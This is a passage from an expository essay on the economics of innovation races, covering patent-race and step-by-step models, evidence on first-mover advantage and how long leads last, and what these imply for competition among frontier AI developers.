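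The model also assumes that every firm correctly foresaw demand and production costs. Igami thought this was unlikely to distort the comparison, because the assumption applies equally to incumbents and entrants. But if incumbents underestimated the smaller drive and entrants did not, the model would wrongly attribute some of the effect of that mistake to other causes.

### Google's caution with chatbots

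When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a profitable search business that a chatbot might displace. Google sells advertisements beside its search results, and people who get an answer from a chatbot have less reason to look at a results page. Google also had its own language model, LaMDA, but had kept it from general release. In Schumpeter's terms, Google had the invention but was slow to turn it into an innovation.

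When employees asked about this at a staff meeting in December 2022, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC. Gizmodo reported that Dean and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought mistakes would hurt Google more than smaller firms. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* linked the risk to the billions of people who use Google's search engine. By March 2023 Google had demonstrated its own chatbot, Bard. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that staff wanted to know the company's plan for AI and search, and managers told them that Bard was not search.

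The executives' explanation is ordinary caution about a chatbot giving bad answers. The replacement effect could delay even a chatbot that gave perfect answers, and might delay it more, since more people would stop using search. Either explanation would lead Google to move more slowly than a start-up, so slowness alone can't distinguish them.

Which questions Google lets a chatbot answer would be more informative. Searches for hotels and insurance attract many advertisers, and most mistakes there do limited harm. Questions about first aid attract fewer advertisers, but a wrong answer could be dangerous. A company worried about revenue would withhold chatbot answers about hotels, while one worried about harmful mistakes would withhold them about first aid. Internal records could also help if they showed whether managers delayed a launch because of forecast advertising losses or measured error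 rates, and whether they launched once the errors fell.

Comparing Google with Microsoft gives some support to the replacement effect. Microsoft also had a reputation to protect, but its search business was much smaller, and it added ChatGPT's technology to its Bing search engine before Google opened Bard to the public. This is only one comparison, and Microsoft had another reason to move quickly, as OpenAI's partner and a major investor.

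Google sped up after ChatGPT appeared, but this has more than one possible explanation, so it doesn't show whether the leader or the challenger has more reason to innovate. In Reinganum's model, an incumbent has less reason to protect an old profit once a rival is about to take it. But a cautious firm might also speed up because ChatGPT had already shown the public that chatbots make mistakes. By then, Google couldn't preempt the technology as Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist does, since OpenAI already had it and other developers were building their own.

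### Developers that undercut their own models

AI developers regularly replace products that are still selling. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost 20% less per token than their predecessors, according to prices that Anthropic and Simon Willison published. The theory predicts this behavior when rivals are close, so it is not evidence against the replacement effect.

Suppose a developer sells ten trillion tokens a month from its old model at a margin of $20 per million tokens, earning $200 million. A better model would sell the same amount at a margin of $15 and earn $150 million. If no rival could match the old model, releasing the new one would lower the developer's earnings by $50 million a month. If a rival were about to force the old model's margin down to $5, keeping the old model would earn only $50 million, and releasing the new one would earn $100 million more.

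Gilbert concludes that competition is more likely to encourage innovation when firms already compete hard over the old product and the new one makes it obsolete. The market for frontier AI models comes close to meeting both conditions. The replacement effect should therefore be weaker for a developer that earns its money from AI models than for a company whose older business faces less competition, as Google's search business did.

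A price cut alone is still poor evidence of pressure from rivals. The cloth monopolist in the earlier example would lower its price from $13 to $11.50 if its cost fell from $10 to $7, even with no competitor. To tell whether falling costs or rivals led to a price cut, an outsider would need to know how much each model costs to run, and whether developers release models earlier when they expect a rival to release one.

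## How racing changes with the gap between rivals

The distance between rivals can matter as much as which of them is ahead. Two firms that are almost level may each spend heavily to pull away, while a firm far behind may give up, allowing the leader to relax. Economists first studied this in patent races, where firms compete until one of them wins a single prize. In later models, the race has no fixed end, and firms can gain and lose the lead repeatedly.

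### How much of the prize the contestants spend

The simplest contest works like a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and losers don't get their money back. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to analyse lobbying.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth $100 million and each spends $25 million. Each has an even chance of winning, worth $50 million, so its expected profit is $25 million. Spending $5 million more would raise one firm's chance to 54.5%, which is worth only $4.5 million, while spending $5 million less would lower its chance to 44.4%, a loss of $5.6 million. Neither firm can gain by changing its budget alone.

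With n equal firms and a prize of V, the same reasoning gives:

spending per firm = V(n − 1)/n²

total spending = V(n − 1)/n

| Number of firms | Each firm spends | All firms spend | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 4 | $18.75 million | $75 million | $6.25 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |

Each additional rival lowers what a single firm spends but raises total spending, which approaches the full value of the prize. Economists call this rent dissipation. How much of the money is wasted depends on what it pays for. Lobbying mostly decides who gets the favour, but a firm that loses a research race may still have learned something it can use in the next one.

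Both firms spend less when one has an advantage. Suppose one firm has better researchers, so that each of its dollars buys three tickets. It wins 75% of the time, and each firm spends $18.75 million instead of $25 million. If each of its dollars buys nine tickets, it wins 90% of the time and each firm spends only $9 million. Neither firm gains much from an extra dollar, because the weaker one will probably lose anyway and the stronger one will probably win.

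### Whether more rivals make each firm try harder

A patent race, unlike a raffle, takes place over time, and a firm that spends more is likely to finish sooner. A model of the race therefore has to specify when firms pay for their research. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm commits its whole research budget at the start, and concluded that more rivals make each firm spend less. Lee and Wilde (1980) assumed that a firm mainly pays as it goes and stops paying when somebody wins, and concluded that more rivals make each firm spend faster. Castañeda (1993), in *Market Structure and Innovation A Survey of Patent Races*, attributes the disagreement entirely to the assumption about cost.

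If the firm commits its budget in advance, another rival makes it more likely that the money will go to waste, so the firm commits less. If it pays as it goes, another rival also shortens the time for which it has to pay. Moreover, winning ends the race, so the winner gives up whatever it was worth to still be in it. A crowded race is worth less to be in, so the gain from winning right away is larger. (Lee and Wilde's result also requires that firms don't react to one another so strongly that spending escalates without limit.)

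In this example, the prize is $100 million and the interest rate is 10%. A firm with a budget of $1 million succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year and must quadruple its budget to double that rate.

| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget committed at the start** | | |
| Each firm's budget | $12.3 million | $8.9 million |
| **Budget paid while the race lasts** | | |
| Each firm's spending per year | $12.9 million | $18.7 million |
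| Average length of the race | 17 months | 7 months |
| Each firm's average total spending | $18.0 million | $10.8 million |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. With running costs, each firm in a four-firm race spends faster than it would in a two-firm race, but for less than half as long, so it spends less in total on average. Under both assumptions, four firms together spend more than two.

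Castañeda notes that in most such models, firms do more research than is best for society, and too many firms take part. This is the business-stealing effect again, since part of the winner's gain comes at the expense of a rival that would have made the same discovery a little later.

### When followers give up

Neither of these models can represent a gap between rivals, because in both, as in the basic growth model, past work brings a firm no closer to success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies races in which past work counts toward success.

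In their first model, a firm's chance of success grows with the time it has spent on research. One firm working alone would make a profit, but if two firms both kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss. The firm that started first then has the race to itself, even if its head start is tiny. The argument works backwards from a later date:

1. As a firm gains experience, it eventually reaches a point where continuing is profitable even if its rival never quits.
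2. The firm that started first reaches this point first. From then on it will certainly stay.
3. At that moment the follower still expects a loss from continuing, so it will quit.
4. Both firms can foresee this. The follower would be paying for research that it will later abandon, so it drops out at the start.

The follower quits even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. It could still make the discovery first by luck, but it can't become the favourite while the leader keeps working.

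The result changes if a follower can leapfrog, meaning become the new favourite. In Fudenberg and colleagues' second model, research has two stages, and a firm that is behind in the first may still finish it before its rival. Suppose the prize is again $100 million and the interest rate 10%. The first stage costs $10 million a year, and a firm completes it at a rate of 0.3 a year. The second costs $20 million a year, and the rate is 0.5 a year. Being alone in the second stage is worth $50 million, but if both firms are in the second stage, the position is worth $27 million to each.

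While both firms are in the first stage, each expects to gain 0.3 × $50 million, or $15 million a year, for a cost of $10 million, so both stay in the race. Once one firm moves to the next stage, the other can only hope to catch up, and its expected gain falls to 0.3 × $27 million, or about $8 million a year. That is less than the cost, so it drops out. The firms therefore compete hard only until one makes the first breakthrough.

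Secrecy also permits leapfrogging. If firms learn about one another's progress only after a delay, a follower can speed up and pass the leader before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny head start again settles the race.

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied a race in which two firms must each complete a series of steps and can change their effort along the way. The leader tries harder than the follower. As in the unequal raffle, both try harder when the gap is smaller, but here the gap changes during the race. If one firm has a run of luck, the other can become discouraged and try less hard, which makes the gap likely to grow.

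### The step-by-step model

Most firms keep competing after one of them makes a discovery. The basic quality-ladder model assumes this too, and in it an outsider needs just one success to take the lead. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues changed the model so that a firm that is behind must catch up with the leader before it can overtake.

In this model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. If the leader moved a second step ahead, its rival would automatically learn the leader's previous step, so the leader gains nothing from more research and does none. The firm behind can do research, and it also has some chance of catching up by copying at no cost.

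The leader earns the margin from the quality-ladder model, 1 − 1/g, and the firm behind earns nothing. When two firms are level, their profits depend on how hard they compete. They earn nothing if they undercut each other down to cost, and each earns half of what a leader would if they collude perfectly. Aghion and colleagues measure the strength of competition by how little profit firms keep when they are level.

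Stronger competition makes firms that are level with their rivals do more research. It reduces what a firm earns by staying level but not what it would earn in the lead, so getting ahead becomes more attractive. This is called the escape-competition effect. Stronger competition also discourages a firm that is behind, because its next success would only bring it into price competition with the leader. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect, because Schumpeter feared that competition would reduce the reward for innovation.

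The total effect depends on how many industries are level at any time, which competition also influences. Take an industry with sales of $1 billion a year, in which a leader earns $250 million. A firm that innovates at a rate of n per year spends $500 million × n² a year on research, and the firm behind copies at a rate of 0.2 a year. Ignoring interest, the model gives these results:

| Profit of each level firm | Innovation rate of each level firm | Innovation rate of the firm behind, without copying | Share of time with a leader | Steps per decade, including catching up |
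|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125 million (full collusion) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 59% | 5.55 |
| $75 million | 0.42 | 0.22 | 67% | 5.66 |
| $0 (price war) | 0.53 | 0.17 | 74% | 5.54 |

The last column rises and then falls, forming the inverted U. When competition is weak, firms that fall behind catch up quickly and level firms are slow to pull ahead. Industries therefore spend more of their time with rivals level, when competition encourages research. When competition is fierce, level firms soon separate and the firm behind is slow to catch up, so industries spend most of their time with one firm in the lead, when competition discourages research.

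The curve in this example is nearly flat because the two effects almost cancel. In this version of the model, the peak is never more than about 10% above either end, and at some copying rates there is no peak. In the example, more competition would always reduce innovation if the firm behind copied at a rate below about 0.1 a year, and would always increase it if the rate were above about 0.33, because the firms would so often be level.

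Competition's discouraging effect on the firm behind is also less certain than the escape-competition effect. In their 2013 survey, Aghion and colleagues point out that drawing level brings a firm closer to taking the lead. Competition makes leading more attractive relative to staying level, so a patient firm may try harder to catch up even though drawing level is itself less profitable.

### Evidence from British and American firms

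To test the model, Aghion and colleagues matched patents to the accounts of 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange. The data cover 17 industries from 1973 to 1994 and give 354 observations, each for one industry in one year. They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often, and they treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition.

They found an inverted U that peaks at an average margin of about 5%, close to the middle of the sample. Their published coefficients imply about 36% fewer weighted patents at a margin of 10% than at the peak, and about 31% fewer at a margin of 1%. These differences are much larger than the simple version of their model can produce. The comparison is rough because patents aren't the same as steps on the model's ladder, but the theory explains the shape of the curve better than the size of the differences.

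Innovation can also raise margins, so a link between them doesn't show which causes the other. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at policies that changed competition for reasons other than innovation, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority. The curve hardly changed. It also had the same shape when they used research spending instead of patents, though that sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

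Two further predictions held. Industries with more competition had wider productivity gaps between their best firm and the rest, and the inverted U was steeper in industries whose firms were similar in productivity.

A later British study tested the role of the gap more directly. According to the 2013 survey, it used more than 32,000 annual observations of firms in 166 industries and measured competition by the entry of foreign companies. Where more foreign companies entered, productivity grew faster in firms near the world frontier and more slowly in firms far from it. This supports the theory more strongly than the inverted U alone, because it separates the firms that competition should spur from those it should discourage.

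Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, questioned the inverted U after Aghion and Howitt won the Nobel prize. In his blog post *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), he pointed out that the plotted data seem to flatten rather than turn down. The original analysis had fitted a quadratic, which can't level off without eventually falling.

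In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), Gelman then reanalysed the data with a curve that could level off. He still found an inverted U, with a probability above 99% that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. But this result assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry, which is doubtful for a sample that includes both computers and leather. In an earlier draft, *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), he also noted that the fitted curves explain very little of the variation in patents.

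American data gave a different result. In another article titled *Competition and Innovation*, Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between the two among listed manufacturing firms in the United States. He used changes in exchange rates, which affect how much foreign competition an industry faces, to separate cause from effect. A modified version of Aghion and colleagues' model could explain both countries' results if firms within British industries were more closely matched than those within American ones, and Hashmi found some support for this in the data. He noted that differences between the samples might also be responsible.

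However, Hashmi's earlier draft (2011) found a positive relationship. It covered 7,789 American firms in 116 industries from 1976 to 2001 and used other measures of foreign competition to identify the effect. Hashmi reconciled this finding with the British results by assuming that American industries were more closely matched than British ones. Because the model can fit either result, depending on which country's firms are closer together, it is hard to test with data of this kind. The sign of the relationship in the United States is also evidently sensitive to how a researcher measures it.

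### Intel without AMD

Comparisons across industries mix businesses that have little in common. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied a single industry, personal computer processors, from 1993 to 2004. Intel and AMD made 95% of these chips. Performance doubled about every seven quarters, and standard speed tests measured it directly, so Goettler and Gordon didn't need to use patents to measure innovation.

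The two economists built a model in which the firms choose prices and research budgets while customers decide whether to upgrade now or wait. They fitted it to data on prices, sales, chip quality and research, and then simulated the market as if AMD had never existed.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quality steps per quarter | 0.599 | 0.624 |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |

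Without AMD, research spending would have doubled, but innovation would have been only 4.2% faster. Prices would have been 50% higher, and consumers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year. The combined total of company profits and consumer benefit would have been about 1% higher under the monopoly, so the harm to consumers would mostly have been a transfer to Intel.

Intel would have kept innovating as a monopolist because processors don't wear out. A monopolist competes mainly with the chips its customers already own, so it can sell them another only if the new one is much better. It can also charge more for that improvement than a firm with a rival can. Goettler and Gordon found that the result could reverse if enough first-time buyers entered the market, since a monopolist can sell to them without improving the product as much.

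Replacing AMD with a second Intel, equal to the first, slowed innovation further, to 0.501 steps a quarter. In this model, price competition between the equal firms lowered the return on research, and this outweighed their stronger desire to escape competition. The escape-competition effect alone should have sped up innovation, since equal rivals should be the most eager to get ahead.

The race depended heavily on how easily the weaker firm could learn from the stronger one. Intel and AMD licensed much of their technology to each other, which made catching up easier. In a model of two equal firms, the difference in value between leading and trailing was $75 billion with this help and more than $300 billion without it. Without that help, the firms competed fiercely at first, and the leader tried hardest when its rival was one step behind. But a firm that fell seven steps behind gave up for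 good, and the leader then slowed down too.

Innovation was fastest between these extremes. When learning from the leader was about 40% as effective as Goettler and Gordon had estimated, two equal firms innovated 11% faster than a monopolist. At that level, a lead was valuable enough to compete for, and a firm that fell behind still had a chance of catching up.

### Which assumptions fit frontier AI

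Gui and Dai's *Power Couple?* (2026) presents a model that is mainly about renewable energy but includes two competing AI developers. The developers first choose how capable to make their AI models and then set prices. Greater capability takes more computing and therefore more electricity. Competition lowers the return to further capability because each developer has only part of the market and its revenue rises more slowly as both improve. Developers therefore become more sensitive to the cost of energy.

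In a large market, this effect is too weak to change the outcome. In one of Gui and Dai's calibrated cases, both developers push to the frontier, using fossil power where necessary, once the market's potential exceeds about $170 billion. A small market has room for only one developer. In a mid-sized market, competition restrains at least one developer enough for renewable power to cover all its electricity. But the model has a single period, so no developer can gain, lose or try to regain a lead. It can show how competition reduces the reward for capability, but not how a close rival might make a developer work harder.

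The assumption of a single prize usually doesn't fit the race between frontier developers, because they replace their models often and one that loses this round can compete in the next. It would fit better if a developer believed that the first AI able to take over AI research would give its owner a permanent lead. The prize would then include the value of every later lead, and the contest formula implies that a few equal rivals would together spend most of that value trying to win.

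Followers in AI also have more reason to stay in the race than those in Fudenberg and colleagues' first model. Developers can see the models their rivals have released but not those still in training, so a follower can catch up unnoticed. A new training method can also start a new stage in which earlier experience counts for less. A developer that could no longer hope to lead might still continue if it could earn enough from cheaper models or specialised tasks. None of the patent-race models include this possibility.

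It is unclear from these models whether another rival makes each developer spend more. Developers commit most of the spending on a data centre in advance, as firms do in Loury's model. Salaries and short-term rentals of computing power are closer to the running costs in Lee and Wilde's model, because a developer can stop paying them if it loses the race.

Copying is common among AI developers, which is one important way the step-by-step model fits them. Developers learn from published research and from one another's products, and some use distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Frequent copying keeps firms close together, which in the model makes competition more likely to increase innovation. But copying also makes a lead less valuable, as in Goettler and Gordon's simulations, so each firm may try less hard to win one. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly rivals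 catch up.

Other parts of the step-by-step model fit AI development badly. Leading AI developers do a great deal of research, whereas the leader in the model does none. There are also more than two leading developers, and different developers lead on different tasks, so even closely matched ones don't compete on price alone. This weakens the escape-competition effect, because closely matched firms keep more of their profit.

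The Intel result should not apply directly to AI either. Many customers pay for AI models by the token and own nothing that lasts, so a monopolist would face little competition from its own past sales. Goettler and Gordon also simulated two firms selling a product that customers buy again each period. In that version, stronger competition discouraged the lagging firm, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, but it made leaders and evenly matched firms innovate faster. There was no inverted U, because the leader never stopped doing research. This version is closer to AI than their main one, and it suggests that competition speeds up the firms at the front even when it discourages those behind them.

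## How long leads have lasted in other industries

In the growth models, a lead is worth more the longer it lasts, but they can't show how long real leads last. Outside AI, researchers have surveyed R&D managers about what keeps rivals away, measured how soon competitors learn of a project or enter a market, and tracked what happened to the firms that entered first. Most of the evidence comes from American companies before 2000. None of these studies follows a set of innovations from launch until the extra profit ran out, so any estimate of how long a lead typically lasts has to combine several kinds of evidence.

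### What keeps rivals away

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a survey of 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers rated ways of protecting the profits from an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a similar survey from 1994, in which 1,478 laboratories gave the percentage of their recent innovations that each method had protected.

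| Method | 1983 survey, products (1–7) | 1983 survey, processes (1–7) | 1994 survey, products | 1994 survey, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Learning curve (costs that fall with experience) | 5.1 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Manufacturing capability | – | – | 46% | 43% |

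Managers rated lead time above patents in every column, and secrecy above patents in every column except products in 1983. A firm can hide a new process inside its factory, but it has to sell a new product to customers, and rivals can then buy it and take it apart. Yet by 1994 managers rated secrecy about as highly as lead time for products, and Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change.

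Drugs were the main exception. Among the 18 industries with the most responses in 1983, drugs were the only one in which a majority of managers rated product patents above every other method. Levin and colleagues argue that courts can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but find it much harder to tell whether parts of two complex machines do the same job in the same way. In most industries, managers said competitors could legally "invent around" a patent. Even drug makers did not rely on patents alone. In 1994 they reported that patents, secrecy and lead time each protected about half of their new products.

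Saying that "lead time" protects a lead is slightly circular, since it doesn't explain why rivals are late. Cohen and colleagues found a partial explanation. Industries where lead time scored highly also tended to have high scores for manufacturing, sales and service. A head start may be worth most to a firm that can use it to build factories and win customers.

Both surveys recorded opinions rather than profits. A 5 on Levin and colleagues' scale may mean different things to different managers. Their sample also left out firms without publicly traded securities, so it missed many start-ups. Cohen and colleagues' percentages are easier to interpret, but they count every innovation equally, whatever its value, so a method that protects only a tenth of a firm's innovations could still protect most of its profit.

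### How long copying takes

Levin and colleagues also asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to affect the market. The table sorts 129 lines of business by their median answer for new products.

| Type of new product | Within a year | 1 to 3 years | More than 3 years | Not possible in time to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
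| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |

In most industries, rivals could match a typical unpatented product within a year, but they usually needed longer if the product was patented or a major innovation. Managers in 105 of 127 lines of business thought that copying a major unpatented product would cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research and development. Copying was unusually easy for the weavers in the loom example, who skipped most of the pioneer's trials.

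Part of a firm's lead comes from the time rivals take to learn what to copy. Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. If development takes longer than 18 months, rivals will often know about a product before it goes on sale. These averages cover only how fast information spreads, and a rival that understands a product may still need years to make it.

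*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between the commercial launch of each of 46 major product innovations and the arrival of competitors. The average gap fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations launched between 1967 and 1986.

Such a change reduces a lead's value to an investor by a smaller proportion than it reduces the lead's length. In the earlier example, a lead earns $4 billion a year and the interest rate is 10%. If the profit ends when the first competitor enters, a lead that lasts an average of 33 years is worth about $31 billion, and one that lasts an average of 3.4 years is worth about $10 billion. The shorter lead is about a tenth as long but about a third as valuable, because profits decades away add little to a lead's present value.

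The first competitor to enter rarely ends the pioneer's profit at once. It may have a worse product or only a small factory, so the gap before entry can understate how long the pioneer stays ahead. The exact figures are less certain than the direction of the change, because 46 innovations spread over a century leave few for each period, and major products are likely to attract competitors sooner than minor ones.

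### First-mover advantage

A first-mover advantage is a benefit that a firm gets from having entered a market before anyone else. It can outlast a lead in quality, since a pioneer may keep its customers after rivals have matched its product. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery popularised the term in *First Movers Advantages* (1988), a review of earlier research that identified three main sources:

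- Technological leadership. The pioneer has made more of the product than anyone else, so its costs may have fallen further, or it may have won a patent race.
- Preempted assets. The pioneer can take the best locations, suppliers or distribution channels before rivals arrive.
- Switching costs. Customers would lose time or money by changing to a later brand.

Lieberman and Montgomery also described disadvantages of being first. The pioneer pays to develop the technology and create the market, while followers can benefit from both. Customers' tastes may change, a new technology may make the pioneer's investment obsolete, and a firm committed to its old product may respond slowly.

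Most of the evidence at the time favoured pioneers. Much of it came from PIMS, a database in which companies described their own businesses. Pioneers in those studies had an average market share of 29%, and 70% of market leaders were pioneers.

### The pioneers that everyone forgot

Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis suspected that these studies had missed the pioneers that failed. For *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), they searched books and periodicals, preferring accounts written while each market was developing, and identified the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories. (They examined another 14 categories, such as soap and flour, that were too old for them to identify the first seller.) The error they found, called survivorship bias, works like this:

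1. Seventeen of the 36 pioneers had stopped selling under their original brand. Their market share was zero.
2. The 19 survivors had an average share of 19%. Across all 36 pioneers, the average was therefore 10%.
3. A researcher who starts with companies that exist today can't find the 17 failures, and so reports 19% instead of 10%.
4. With the real pioneer forgotten, a successful follower may come to regard itself as the pioneer. In PIMS, 52% of businesses called themselves one of the pioneers, including several competitors in the same market. Counting these followers raises the average again.

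Golder and Tellis attributed about half of the gap between their 10% and the usual 30% to the missing failures. They thought most of the rest probably came from followers mislabelled as pioneers, which is a separate error.

Only four of the 36 pioneers still led their markets, and Golder and Tellis credited early entry without reservation for one of them, Crisco shortening. Coca-Cola was another of the four, but its original recipe contained cocaine, which may have done more than early entry to bring customers back.

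The firms that led once a market began to grow did much better than the pioneers. They had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, but 53% of them were still leaders, with an average share of 28%. For example, in 1950 Chux sold disposable nappies, 11 years before Pampers, and 3M sold a copying machine, nine years before Xerox. Golder and Tellis thought the early leaders succeeded because they recognised an opportunity and committed large resources to it.

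In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, pioneers led for a median of five years and an average of 12, because a few very long leads raised the average. Leads also vary widely in the basic growth model, but the median there is about 70% of the average, compared with about 40% in these categories. Sixteen cases are weak evidence about the shape of the distribution, but they are a reason not to treat the average as typical.

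The number of failures depends on how researchers define the market. Golder and Tellis named Dubroni, which entered in 1864, as the pioneer of instant photography, 83 years before Polaroid. Dubroni's failure is weak evidence of how long Polaroid could charge high prices for a very different camera. Lieberman and Montgomery raised this problem in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), asking whether "first" should mean first with the technology, first with a product or first to develop the market.

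Golder and Tellis also measured market share, not profit. A pioneer that disappeared after ten years may have earned an excellent return before then, which is all that Schumpeter's theory requires. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon compared the methods of earlier studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (1997), and found that studies using market share were much more likely to find an advantage than those using profit or survival. They found little evidence that leaving out failed firms affected the results, which counts against part of Golder and Tellis's explanation. But followers mislabelled as pioneers could still have distorted the studies they compared.

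A later study, published by William Boulding and Markus Christen in 2003, found that being first lowered long-term profits on average, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Lieberman now doubts that anyone can settle whether moving first is generally an advantage, partly because firms that choose to go first differ from those that wait. He thinks large companies should usually be fast followers, while a small start-up has little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche within one.

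### How much of the benefit innovators keep

In a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus estimated that innovators across the whole American economy captured about 2.2% of the social surplus from new technology between 1948 and 2001. The social surplus is the total benefit to buyers and sellers, after costs.

He reached this figure by combining two numbers. He estimated from national data that innovators kept about 7% of the benefit at first, and he judged that their extra profit eroded by about 20% a year as rivals caught up.

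Suppose an innovation saves the economy $100 million a year forever. At an interest rate of 10%, the saving is worth $1 billion today. The innovator earns $7 million a year at first, and this profit shrinks by 20% a year. The formula for the value of a lead works here too, with erosion in place of overtaking:

value of the profit = $7 million / (0.10 + 0.20) = $23 million

That is 2.3% of the total, close to Nordhaus's figure. If the profit never eroded, it would be worth $70 million, or 7%. So the share is small mostly because innovators capture little at the start, and their short leads then reduce it by about two-thirds. At an interest rate of 5%, the innovator's share would be only 1.4%, because benefits in the distant future, which go almost entirely to customers, would count for more.

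An innovator can earn a good return from a small share of the benefit. If the innovation in the example cost $15 million to develop, the innovator would still make a profit of $8 million. The figure also doesn't measure how strong the incentive was for a particular firm, because an innovator may also gain by taking profits from a rival, and these transfers cancel out in national totals.

The estimate also rests on national productivity figures, which include progress from publicly funded research and from small improvements that nobody hoped to profit from. Counting only the benefits of commercial innovation would make the innovators' share larger. But the figures miss part of the value of entirely new products, and including it would make the share smaller. The 20% erosion rate is a judgement, and changing it to 10% in the example would raise the share from 2.3% to 3.5%. None of these changes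 would overturn the main conclusion, which Nordhaus repeated in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) after extending the analysis to major industries.

Even so, some firms stay very profitable for decades. One reason is that 2.2% is an average, which a few firms can greatly exceed while many others earn nothing extra. A firm can also keep its profit by innovating repeatedly. If the innovator in the example made a similar improvement every year, its extra profit would level off at about $35 million a year, even though the profit from each improvement would halve in about three and a half years. Some lasting profits have other sources, such as a network of users or control of a scarce resource, which needn't erode when rivals match the product.

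### What made leads longer or shorter

Leads tended to last longer in these conditions:

- The product was hard to copy even for a rival that could examine it. Levin and colleagues found that guided missiles and some industrial machines were expensive to duplicate with or without a patent, presumably because they were so complex.
- The technology and the market changed slowly. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla reached this conclusion from a theoretical model in 2005. A later study of European mobile phone companies supports it. As UCLA Anderson Review reports, the pioneers of 2G networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when 3G arrived.
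- The leader kept replacing its own product. Golder and Tellis give the example of Gillette, which stayed ahead in safety razors by bringing out new ones that took sales from the old.
- Each customer made the product more useful to the others, as on a social network. Even a fast follower then struggles to attract users, although a pioneer that misjudges what they want may find its platform hard to change.

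They tended to be shorter in these:

- Rivals could design a different product that did the same job without infringing the patent.
- Knowledge moved with people. In about a third of the lines of business that Levin and colleagues surveyed, hiring a rival's researchers was among the best ways to learn about its new processes. They did not test whether leads were shorter there, but faster learning should have that effect.
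- The product was a durable good, such as a dishwasher or a video recorder. Two-thirds of Golder and Tellis's pioneers in durable goods failed, compared with 28% in goods such as food and detergent. They put this down to faster technological change.

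## What a lead earns a frontier AI developer

A developer can make money on every AI model it sells and still lose money every year, because it pays to train the next model while the current one is on sale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained this with invented figures in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel objected that a developer without a next model would soon have no profit. Anthropic has since published its accounts, and some of OpenAI's have leaked, so we can check both arguments against real figures.

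### Profitable models and a loss-making company

In Amodei's example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 75%. After subtracting the cost of training, the model has earned $2 billion. But the company also spends $10 billion that year training the next model, so its loss for the year is $7 billion.

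Suppose later models earn in the same proportion, and training costs stop rising after the third model:

| Year | Revenue from current model | Cost of running it | Cost of training the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | −$7 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | −$70 billion |
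| 4 | $400 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | +$200 billion |

Every model here brings in three times its training cost after running costs, which leaves a profit of twice the training cost. The company loses money for three years only because each model costs ten times as much to train as the one before. It would break even if the next model cost exactly three times as much.

Most of the outcome depends on the last and largest model. By the end of year 3 the company has lost $78 billion in total, and it recovers only if that model, which cost $100 billion to train, brings in $400 billion in sales. If sales were only $100 billion at the same gross margin, they would not cover the model's training cost.

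### What happens when training costs level off

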